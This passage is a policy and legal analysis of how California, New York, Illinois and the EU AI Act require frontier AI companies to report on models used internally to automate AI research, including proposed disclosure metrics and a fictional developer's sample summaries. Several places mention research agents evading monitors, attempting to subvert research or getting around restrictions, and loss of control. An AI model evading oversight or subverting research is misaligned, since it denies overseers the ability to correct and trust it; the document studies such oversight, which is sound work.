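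New York will probably have the most influence over a shared summary. A company that wants to file every six months needs DIGIT's agreement, and if DIGIT refuses, the company would gain little from a slower schedule elsewhere. If DIGIT issues a template, a company could send the longer document to everyone or keep a shorter version for California and Illinois. Separate versions would reveal less to those two states, but they would take more work and could prompt awkward questions if officials compared them.

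Officials might be able to compare the two states' internal-use summaries without any new law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's act allows DIGIT to pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies. The equivalent clause in Illinois mentions only incident reports, so Illinois might be able to receive New York's summaries but not send its own.

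## Do the EU's rules reach models used only inside a company?

The EU's rules cover a model that a company sells in Europe, including the months before launch when only its own staff can use it. It is unsettled whether they also cover a model that never leaves the company. The answer matters because companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice must describe how they use a model to develop other models. California, New York and Illinois don't require that description.

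### A binding law and a voluntary code

The AI Act applies to every "provider" of a general-purpose model. A provider is a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Some models carry "systemic risk", which means large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models have extra duties. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers.

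The General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice sets out one way to meet the duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, concerns systemic risk. Signing is voluntary and creates no automatic presumption that a company complies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how it does so, for example by analyzing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's.

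The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports Meta's refusal to sign. So of the five companies that Winshell counted under California's law, only Meta has not signed the safety and security chapter. The experts who led the drafting expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to 5 to 15 companies, so the chapter may have no practical effect for some signatories.

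### The argument for covering internal use

The dispute arises from the Act's distinction between a model and a system. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus whatever lets it act, such as an interface, tools and access to the company's files. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to a company that places a system on the EU market or "puts it into service" there, but for general-purpose models the article mentions only placing them on the market.

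Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, tests the arguments on both sides and concludes that the question is still open. The argument for coverage that Pistillo finds more persuasive has four steps:

1. To do research, a model needs computing power, access to code and permission to run things. Connecting it to these makes it part of an AI system.
2. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company does this when it gives the system to its staff in the EU.
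3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system of its own and put that system into service.
4. The company therefore owes the duties of a model provider, even though no customer has ever used the model.

The first two steps are fairly safe. The agents that Anthropic and OpenAI use for research write code and run experiments, so they are clearly more than bare models. The third step is less certain because a recital explains a law and doesn't create duties by itself. The EU's top court lets a recital clarify an article but not override it. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, calls the rule a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction" and regrets that the Commission hasn't explained its limits. It describes the rule only for systems that a company places on the market and doesn't mention systems it keeps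 for itself.

Pistillo also considers a more direct route, reading "placing on the market" broadly. Article 3(10) covers supplying a model for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A company that gives a model to its own engineers is arguably supplying it in this sense. Pistillo doubts this reading because "placing on the market" would then mean almost the same as "putting into service", and lawmakers would have had little reason to use both phrases.

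Two other provisions could apply to the system even if nobody has placed the model on the market. Article 2(1)(b) covers anyone in the EU who uses an AI system for their work, and Article 2(1)(c) covers systems run elsewhere if people use their output in the EU. An engineer in Dublin who runs code that an agent wrote in California might bring that agent under the Act. But the Act requires the reports that matter here from model providers, so a company could fall under either provision without having to file one.

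### The argument against

The simplest objection is that Article 2(1)(a) mentions "putting into service" for systems but not for models. The natural inference is that lawmakers wanted to regulate general-purpose models only when a company supplies them to others. Article 3(63) supports this reading, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. In ordinary language, a model that debugs its successor's training run is used for research.

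Pistillo argues that this exclusion ends once a model is on the market, and that a model is on the market as soon as it is used inside a system. This is consistent, but Pistillo also argues that a model can hardly do useful research without a system around it, so the exclusion would cover very little, mainly models that are not used for much.

Pistillo also points out that if the Act left out internal general-purpose models, it would cover an in-house system built on a narrow, weaker model but not one built on the company's most capable model. That would be a strange way to regulate risk, but the argument isn't decisive. Pistillo acknowledges that other commentators describe the duties for general-purpose models as a "light" version of those for systems, and a lighter regime could well start later.

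Article 2(6) exempts a model or system if its developer built it specifically for scientific research and development and uses it for that "sole purpose". An agent used only for research might qualify, but a model that also answers customers' questions or drafts contracts for the legal department has more than one purpose. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which gets no such exemption once the system is in use.

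A model that a company trains only to do AI research is a harder case, because the Act doesn't define scientific research. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and as product-oriented if it aims to develop a product. By analogy, training a model to misbehave in order to study the behavior would be scientific, while working out how to use training chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

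The comparison is more convincing on purpose than on scale. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly science, as Pistillo concedes, and the EU's data protection law treats scientific research broadly, including privately funded work. Purpose is also an imperfect test, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in a later product. Even so, a frontier developer would struggle to show that a model used to improve its next commercial release serves only science.

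Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they reach the market or go into service. The exemption covers research *on* a model, such as training and testing it, but not research the model later does itself. Pistillo reads the exemption as ending when staff start using the model. That date may be hard to determine for a model that the company keeps retraining.

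These two exemptions therefore give a typical research agent only weak protection from the EU's rules. The wording of Article 2(1)(a) and another sentence in Recital 97 are bigger obstacles to applying the rules.

### Is research an "essential" internal process?

The recital that supports the case for coverage also exempts a provider from its duties when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exemption in a footnote but doesn't address it in the main argument, although it is the passage that deals most directly with internal use.

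The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give in-house use that falls outside the exception as an example of placing a model on the market. The example covers using a model for work that is essential to something the company supplies to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. Pistillo cites this example in support of coverage but quotes only the words "used for internal processes", without the condition. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the example with its condition. The Guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the Guidelines.

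So the Commission accepts that a model can be on the market without any customer using it. It remains unclear when AI research is "essential", and neither document has an example from a research department.

A company could argue that it would keep selling its current model if all its research stopped, and that people could do the research without AI, but more slowly. Many experiments lead nowhere and are not essential to any product. But a frontier developer's business depends on releasing better models, and its existing models now do much of the work of building them. Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, so Anthropic would find it hard to argue that Claude is not essential to its next release.

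Whether an internal use counts as essential may depend on the task. Writing the production code for a model about to go on sale, or generating its training data, looks essential, while exploring ideas that might matter in three years does not. If the Commission takes this view, the case for covering internal models gets stronger as AI research becomes more automated, because a company that could no longer build its products without AI could hardly claim the exception.

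### When the company later sells the model

The dispute matters less for a model that the company eventually sells in Europe. According to the European Commission, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, the main training that builds its general abilities, and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards. The provider must assess systemic risk throughout. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, as Pistillo notes. Today's rules would require a provider to assess systemic risk during a period like that.

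Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to keep testing a model at "trigger points." These can be based on dates, training compute, stages of development, or changes in who can use the model and which tools it has. A company could therefore schedule a test for the day all its researchers get access, or the day an agent gets permission to launch training runs. These tests can be quick and automated, but a full risk assessment is due, at the latest, before the model goes on the market.

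The company chooses its own trigger points but must justify them in its Safety and Security Framework, which the AI Office receives unredacted. California's framework duty doesn't require a developer to say which events lead to a test. Under Measure 4.2, signatories of the Code also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If a company did not judge them acceptable while only researchers had the model, it would have to reduce the risks before continuing.

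A signatory doesn't have to send the results to the AI Office as they come in. The Office may see them only in the Model Report, the main document a signatory must provide about each model.

### What a Model Report would reveal

Placing a model on the market triggers the requirement for a Model Report. The company must give the AI Office access to the report by then, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version. The interim version must explain why the risks are acceptable but doesn't have to describe how the company uses the model.

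Under Measure 7.1, the company must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The chapter's glossary treats anything after "including" as a required minimum, so a company can't describe customer use and leave out its own research. The description must also cover the months of internal use before launch, because it includes past use. No other reporting duty in the EU or the three states comes closer to requiring companies to disclose research automation.

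But the company only has to provide a description. It doesn't have to report what share of the code the model wrote, how many agents are running or which decisions the model made without approval. "Our researchers use the model for coding, data generation and evaluation" might satisfy the wording, and would be equally true whether AI did 5% of the company's research or 60%.

Some other items could fill in the picture:

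- Measure 7.1 also requires a description of the versions that the company sells or uses, and of how their safeguards differ. This could bring in a "helpful-only" version that only researchers have.
- Under Measure 7.3, the company must report the results of every evaluation that helps explain the model's systemic risks, with comparisons to human performance where they exist. If the company tested whether the model could do a researcher's job, the result probably belongs here.
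- Measure 7.3 also requires a general description of how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, "including through the use of other AI models". Together with the question about expected use in Measure 7.1, this gives the AI Office some idea of the company's plans for research automation.

Over a year or two, a series of reports could show the use of AI in research spreading from coding to experiments and planning, if the company described that use in similar terms each time.

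### When a company must update the report

Under Measure 7.6, a company must revise a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One example in the Code is a material change in how people use the model. Separately, the company must send a new version at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

Research automation could rise rapidly without triggering either update. Suppose the share of a company's research led by AI rises as fast as Anthropic estimates its own did in 2026, but the company keeps using the same model with the same tools. The company could argue that its safety case still holds, so no early update is due. It could also skip the six-monthly update, because the Code waives it when a model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (roughly, the tools and permissions it has) haven't changed.

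Capabilities and tools usually change within six months. Anthropic's rise took place across several models, and a company that releases a better model every few months has to write a new report each time. The gap is more serious for an older model that stays in use inside the company after a newer one replaces it as the company's best product, because the six-monthly duty no longer applies to it.

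### Does the Code treat automated research as a risk?

Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research isn't one of the four, but an appendix lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the possible sources of systemic risk. The definition of loss of control also mentions models "autonomously creating or improving" other AI models as one way it might happen.

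Under the Code, signatories must consider research automation when they identify a model's risks. They may conclude that it adds little, but they have to describe how they reached that conclusion. This gives the AI Office a better basis for questions than California's officials have under SB 53, which covers only assessments of the harms it lists.

The Framework could also contain a company's own forecast for research automation, which the AI Office would receive. For each systemic risk that a company divides into levels, it must estimate when it will have a model above the highest level its models have reached so far. That estimate would cover research automation if the company defined a level of loss-of-control risk by a model's ability to do AI research. The Code doesn't require levels of that kind, but several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have research thresholds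 in their voluntary safety policies that they could reuse.

Companies must also review the Framework every year, or sooner if a change in how they develop models is likely to make the risks of at least one model unacceptable. Handing most research decisions to AI agents could be such a change, though the company itself would judge whether it was.

### Notice while a model is still in training

The AI Office first learns about a model from a notification under Article 52. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Because providers reserve computing power well in advance, under the Guidelines they should estimate the total number of operations before the large pre-training run starts, and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification can therefore arrive months before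 a release, and before the model can do any research.

A company's report to the Commission contains little about research automation. The only number in it is the company's estimate of the training compute, which is given to two significant figures with an explanation of how the company made it. The Future of Life Institute explains that this total includes computing used to generate training data with other models, but not failed experiments or research-only runs. The estimate would therefore leave out most of the work of agents testing ideas for a new model.

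The European Commission hasn't been consistent about whether the duty covers models that will never go on sale. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it says companies must notify it when they know they are "developing one of the most advanced models", which would seem to cover any model above the threshold. Its FAQ describes the duty more narrowly, as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". This version fits the Act's definition of a provider better. A company that hasn't decided whether to release a model would be wise to notify the Commission anyway, because waiting for the decision would make the notification late.

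### A model that never leaves California

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and gives it to 500 of its researchers in San Francisco. For six months, the model writes training code and runs experiments for the company's next product. The company has signed the Code and sells other models in Europe, but it never offers this one to anyone outside the company. The table shows what the AI Office would receive about the model under each reading of the Act, and how that would differ if the company changed its plans.

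| Reading or change of facts | Article 52 notice | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Only supplying a model to others counts | No | No |
| Own use in the EU counts, but all the researchers are in California | No | No |
| Own use in the EU counts, and the company gives access to staff in Dublin | Yes | Yes, by the time they get access |
| Essential internal processes count, and this research qualifies | Yes | Yes, by the time the research begins |
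| The company decides to sell the model in Europe after all | Yes | Yes, by the launch, covering the six months of research |

Even Pistillo's argument fails on the original facts, because Article 3(11) requires own use "in the Union". Use by a single engineer in Dublin could change the result, so a company could easily avoid the rules by keeping its European staff off the model.

The Commission's test might be harder to avoid. If the research is essential to a product, the product's European customers could provide the link to the EU, wherever the researchers work. But the Guidelines don't make clear whether the internal process has to take place in Europe, and a company could reasonably argue that using a model in San Francisco doesn't place it on the European market.

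California's law, by contrast, covers this model without dispute if the company meets the revenue test. On the default schedule, the company would have to send Cal OES two summaries over the six months if it had made assessments to summarize. But it wouldn't have to tell Cal OES what work the model did, whereas a Model Report would have to describe it.

Even if the company had no reporting duties to the EU for this model, the AI Office might still learn something about it from other sources. The Model Report for the company's next product must describe how the company developed it, including the training method and data. Reports on its existing products must outline any plans to use other AI models in developing them further. The AI Office can also raise internal research in the "technical compliance dialogues" it has held with providers since 2025, and since August 2026 it has had formal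 powers to request information. But unless the office asks, the company probably wouldn't have to name the internal model or estimate how much of the research the model had done.

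## Would an internal-use summary show how much research is automated?

A company could comply with all three state laws without giving officials any figure on research automation. The laws require assessments of catastrophic risk, but someone tracking research automation needs to know its extent (how much of the work AI does) and its effect on speed (how much faster AI improves as a result). Risk, extent and speed can change separately. For example, a company that hands most of its experiments to closely watched agents might run much less risk of catastrophe than one that gives a single poorly monitored agent access to its model weights.

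### Heavy automation can go with low risk

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only large-scale harm from three kinds of conduct by a model, none of which concerns the pace of research. If AI doubled the speed of a company's research and nobody foresaw such harm, the company would have no catastrophic risk to report.

The most direct link between research automation and these harms is loss of control. To judge how likely a research agent is to evade its developer's control, an assessor would need to know how many agents can edit training code and who reads their changes.

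Internal use could also lead to catastrophic harm less directly, through the next model. Suppose agents speed up research so much that a company trains a model able to help design a biological weapon before its safeguards are ready. SB 53 covers the risk that a developer's use of "a frontier model" will materially contribute to deaths in an incident involving "a frontier model", and the wording doesn't require the two models to be the same. On this reading, a study of research acceleration could count as an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company could answer that the harm is too remote to be "foreseeable and material", which would be hard to disprove before the dangerous model exists.

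Anthropic's June 2026 legislative proposal avoids the problem by making AI that automates its own research a separate category of catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The other categories are biological weapons, cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control, all of which SB 53 already covers in some form.

Risk can be judged low even when the automation of research may be far advanced. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR read a private version of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An official told only that the risk was "low" would not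 know that the models might have crossed this threshold.

The risk rating may also be less well supported than it looks. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. The evaluator METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company hadn't adequately supported this rating. METR could judge the argument because it had read it, along with some non-public material. State officials will usually see less, since the laws require risk summaries but not the underlying evaluation data, as Kwon and Casper point out.

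### Could company thresholds bring it in?

There is a good argument that the summaries will cover research automation anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for automated research in their safety policies, and a company can't know whether it has crossed one without some kind of assessment. SB 53 requires each company to comply with its own framework and to summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the result should reach Cal OES.

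Whether this works depends on what the threshold measures and which document contains it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has a threshold that the company can meet in either of two ways:

- Its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.
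- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

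Because AI progress compounds, doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples its computing power in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). At one and a half times the normal rate, the gain would be 27-fold (9 to the power of 1.5), and Anthropic could still truthfully report that it hadn't met the acceleration test. A yes-or-no answer therefore leaves out most of what an observer would want to know about speed.

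Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't meet the test either. Anthropic (2026) reworded the threshold in April after readers pointed out that the text was unclear on this. The fourfold gain its staff estimated in March wouldn't have been enough on its own.

Neither test exactly matches what SB 53 covers. The substitution test is about what models could do, whether or not the company uses them that way. The acceleration test does concern internal use, since Anthropic has to ask whether automation caused the speed-up. But its result is a rate of progress, which clearly belongs in a summary only once someone connects it to a risk of deaths or damage.

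Anthropic also keeps this policy separate from its compliance with SB 53. In a footnote, it says that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and that it deals with legal definitions in separate compliance frameworks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, and describes it as covering cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Automated research isn't on that list. If Anthropic failed to test its models against the research threshold, it might break its voluntary policy without breaking California law.

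The document in which a company sets its threshold for automated research therefore matters. Under SB 53, a framework must describe the thresholds that a developer uses to identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". A company that included automated research among them would have accepted that it is connected to catastrophic risk, and would struggle to justify leaving its assessments of internal models out of the summary. It would have more room to argue for omitting them if the threshold appeared only in a voluntary policy.

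The same question arises for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Charnock and colleagues cite, applies to any internal agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, so it could require an assessment long before release. But research automation can also grow without a jump in capability, for example if the company gives an existing agent better tools and wider permissions, and OpenAI might not reassess the agent after such a change. If Google DeepMind tested a model against its research threshold only before release, the result would reveal little about the months when staff were already using it.

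A better reason to expect informative summaries is that SB 53 requires them to cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, including one that a company makes outside its SB 53 framework. Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover its released models and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. These include, at a minimum, any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any model it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

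Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers several kinds of catastrophic harm "emerging from internal usage" and has an appendix on how the company monitors that usage. California's duty seems to cover at least this part of the report. This part may also reveal more about research automation than a finding on the research threshold would. Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on how heavily people rely on AI systems and how much access the systems have to sensitive assets, and according to the policy, the most likely near-term case is AI companies' own internal use. An assessor can't judge that reliance and access without looking at how models do research.

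Still, Anthropic only has to summarize this assessment for the state. It publishes the full report on its website with redactions, so the summary could easily contain less than the published version.

A finding about one model may also differ from a finding about the whole company. In November Anthropic stated that, based on expected progress, it had met its research threshold. A day earlier, the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had stated that this model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two statements are compatible because the card covers one model, while the company's statement is a forecast for its research as a whole. A summary that covered a company's models one by one could leave out the company-wide finding.

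Thresholds also change, so two summaries reporting "threshold not met" six months apart might refer to different tests. In early February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold at the time for automating entry-level research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and it has since revised the research threshold.

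### What a useful summary would contain

Charnock and colleagues listed 15 things that developers should disclose about models doing research and other privileged work in-house, partly to guide what companies put in their confidential filings. The table below compares this list with what the rules require. The state column refers to the public frameworks because the legislatures did not specify what the summaries must contain. "General approach" means that a company must describe how it handles the subject, in more detail for New York, but need not give facts about a particular model. The EU column assumes that the model needs a Model Report.

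| Item | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | | |
| How internal models relate to released ones | No | Yes, for versions of the same model |
| Scores on a few benchmarks of AI research | No | If they help explain systemic risk |
| Share of internal inference that goes to these models | No | No |
| How their capabilities differ from those of public models | No | Partly |
| **Usage** | | |
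| Kinds of tasks they do | No | Yes |
| How long they work without human steering | No | No |
| Share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how | No | No |
| **Safety mitigations** | | |
| Safeguards in place | General approach | Yes |
| How the company has stress-tested them | General approach | If the results help explain systemic risk |
| Scores on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor the model | No | If they help explain systemic risk |
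| **Governance** | | |
| Prohibited uses | Not specifically | Not specifically |
| Rules for staff and channels for reporting incidents | General approach | General approach |
| Concerning behaviors the company monitors, and planned responses | General approach | Partly, through incident reports |
| How the company reviews and updates its practices | General approach | General approach |
| Who has access | No | Not specifically |

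The Code comes much closer to this list than the state laws do, mainly because signatories must describe how they use a model. But neither the states nor the Code requires the three figures that would reveal most about the extent of automation: the share of inference, the time models work without steering, and the share of changes that a human expert reviews. (Inference is the computing that runs a model, as opposed to training it.)

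Each of these figures would be fairly easy to state. Charnock and colleagues suggest averaging the share of inference over the month before the report. They ask only whether models generally work without steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Even that rough answer would help an official distinguish a coding assistant from an agent that runs experiments overnight.

Charnock and colleagues recognize that reporting the full list would be a burden, so they pick out four priorities: the behaviors a company monitors and how it would respond, the differences in capability between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of training-pipeline changes that human experts review. Only the last measures automation directly. They see little downside to reporting it, but suggest that a fuller version that also tracked the defects found might belong in private filings, because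 it could expose gaps in oversight.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) start with research automation and ask how to measure it. They are especially interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap if agents produce more work than people can check, but it can also narrow it, because agents leave detailed logs that other AI systems can search. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics in four groups.

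| Type of metric | What the company would measure | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; how AI, people and mixed teams compare; whether oversight catches a model told to sabotage research; misalignment; the yearly fall in computing needed to reach a given score | None | Test results that help explain systemic risk, but not the trend in computing |
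| Surveys | Staff estimates of how much AI helps; AI's role in high-stakes decisions | None | None |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work, by level of review; attempts by AI to subvert research | Only the gravest attempts, as incidents | Only serious incidents |
| Organization | Number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; computing as a share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | None | Possibly permissions, as part of how the company uses a model |

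The survey on high-stakes decisions would come closest to showing whether AI directs research or only carries it out. When staff approved a large training run, they would record whether an AI system had proposed the options, analyzed the data or made a recommendation they adopted without significant changes. Chan and colleagues consider the results highly sensitive because they would reveal how a company makes decisions and sets its strategy. They also warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

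Other metrics are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If a company spends more on computing relative to salaries, AI may be taking over work from people, or the company may be training larger models. A falling headcount would suggest automation, but companies may also keep hiring while AI takes over much of the work, because the tasks that still need people, such as setting the direction of research, become bottlenecks.

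Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. For example, if AI played a larger role in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common, officials would have more reason to worry than if they saw either change alone.

Some of the metrics are evidence about catastrophic risk as well as automation. A list of what agents may do without approval, a count of their attempts to subvert research, and the defect rate at each level of review all help show whether a model could evade control. A careful assessor would want this information, and including it in a summary would fit the law's purpose. Headcount, spending and productivity estimates are much less relevant to the harms SB 53 covers. Summaries are therefore more likely to show how much research is automated than how much automation speeds it up.

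Chan and colleagues recommend that confidential reporting to governments start with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power and computing's share of research spending. California already has a confidential channel that could be used to report all four. Companies could also reuse figures they collect for other purposes. Anthropic now publishes measures of how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power.

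Better figures wouldn't show officials when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticizes the metrics for lacking a clear cut-off for excessive automation. Some are also lagging indicators. A rise in defects, for instance, shows that oversight has weakened only after the errors have happened. This is a good reason not to use the metrics as a pass-or-fail test, but they could still help an official decide which company to question and what to ask.

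### Two summaries for the same company

Suppose a fictional developer called Northfield uses two frontier models internally, one of which it has never released. It assesses its internal use for the third quarter of the year and sends Cal OES this summary:

> Northfield assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models between 1 July and 30 September. Employees use the models for software engineering, research and general business tasks. The assessment covered weapons assistance, cyberattacks and loss of control, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Northfield restricts the models' access to sensitive systems and monitors their activity. It found these safeguards adequate and the catastrophic risk from internal use low.

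This is arguably enough for all three states. Northfield has identified the assessment, the risks it considered and the result, and the laws don't clearly ask for more. But it could have based a different summary on the same assessment:

> Northfield assessed the same risks for two models, Model 1 (released) and Model 2 (used only by employees). It found the catastrophic risk from internal use low, based on the following facts. Northfield made 8,000 changes to its training code, up from 4,000 in the second quarter. A human expert reviewed 38% of them before they took effect, down from 71%, and AI systems alone reviewed the rest. The typical agent session ran for three hours without human input, up from 50 minutes. Agents could start small experiments without approval, but not full training runs. For six of nine full training runs, employees adopted an AI system's recommended settings without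 significant changes. Running models inside the company used 22% of research computing power, up from 12%. Monitors flagged 14 attempts by agents to get around restrictions, none of which Northfield judged serious.

An official who reads the first summary learns that Northfield made an assessment, uses its models for research in some way and considers the risk low. The official doesn't learn that one model is unreleased, or whether AI fixes small bugs or runs whole projects. Northfield could send the same text every quarter with new dates while AI took over most of its research.

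Even so, a series of such summaries might be worth reading closely. If "research" appeared for the first time in the list of tasks, or "low" became "moderate", an official would have a reason to call the company. But such changes would depend on how Northfield chose to word each summary, and its lawyers would probably prefer to keep the wording the same.

The figures in the second summary imply that human experts reviewed about 2,840 changes in the second quarter and 3,040 in the third, while the number of changes that no human expert had reviewed rose from 1,160 to 4,960. The percentage reviewed by human experts therefore fell because the amount of new code grew faster than they could review it, not because they reviewed less. An official might reasonably ask how often the AI reviewers miss a serious flaw.

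The longer sessions suggest that agents were taking on bigger tasks, and the computing figures suggest that they were doing more of them. If Northfield's total research computing also doubled, the computing it used to run models would have grown by a factor of about 3.7. Some of that might have gone to generating training data or testing safety, so the official couldn't attribute all of it to research agents. The figures on training runs show that AI had some influence over expensive decisions, but not who chose the research questions or whether the recommended settings were any good.

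The official still wouldn't know how much faster Northfield's models were improving, because agents can write thousands of changes that add little. It would help to report one of Chan and colleagues' metrics, which tracks how much less computing a company needs each year to reach a fixed score. But better data or larger training runs can also produce efficiency gains, so Northfield would have to explain how much of the gain came from automation.

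Northfield has little reason to send the second version if the first is acceptable. The second takes more work to prepare and may prompt difficult questions, and Northfield would have to be able to defend every figure in it. The figures would be more useful for following Northfield from quarter to quarter than for comparing it with other companies, since a rival could report a 70% review rate by counting a quick glance as a review.

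## Who sees the information, and how soon?

In California, only some staff at Cal OES can see an internal-use summary, and they have no express power to show it to anyone else. New York's new office will be able to pass the summaries it receives to other government bodies. The EU's AI Office gets more detail than either state, but often not until a model goes on sale. None of these rules requires a company to tell the public how it uses its models in research.

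### California's need-to-know rule

The California Legislature told Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to reports on internal use to personnel "with a specific need to know", but didn't define that need. The summaries would be useful evidence for the Department of Technology's review of SB 53's definitions, but neither the department nor the legislators deciding whether to strengthen the duty have an express right to see them.

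SB 53 also exempts the summaries from the state's Public Records Act, so Cal OES can refuse a journalist's request for one. The need-to-know rule goes further by barring the agency from releasing a summary voluntarily. Neither rule binds the company, which may publish whatever it has sent.

Section 22757.13(e) allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to send reports of critical safety incidents, and reports from employees whom the whistleblower chapter protects, to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". It does not mention internal-use summaries. The omission looks deliberate, because the next subdivision, on public records, lists the summaries along with both kinds of report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the sharing power in the same narrow terms in September 2025.

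Kwon and Casper describe this sharing more broadly. Shortly after discussing the quarterly summaries, they write that the Attorney General or Cal OES may send "reports" to these bodies, without noting which reports the law names. The law's text supports the narrower reading but doesn't forbid all sharing. It refers to "personnel" without specifying whose, and Cal OES is itself a governor's office, so one of the governor's advisers could plausibly claim a need to know. A federal agency would have a weaker claim.

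Under the narrow reading, if a safety employee told the Attorney General that research agents were evading their monitors, the state could forward the report to the federal government. Oddly, Cal OES would have no express power to forward a company summary describing the same problem.

Lawmakers may not learn much from the annual reports due from January 2027 either. Neither Cal OES's report nor the Attorney General's, which covers employee reports, has to mention the summaries.

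### New York can pass summaries on

The final text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is looser. DIGIT must take "all reasonable precautions" to limit access to personnel "authorized to know the information", which lets the office decide whom to authorize. Under section 1422(5), it may send internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Before sharing a report, New York's officials "may consider" risks to trade secrets and security, which California's officials must "strongly consider".

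The act doesn't limit "other governmental entities" to those in New York, so DIGIT could send a summary to California's governor or legislature, although Cal OES has no express power to give them its own copy. Because a company can use the same text in both states, California officials might learn from DIGIT what the company had told Cal OES.

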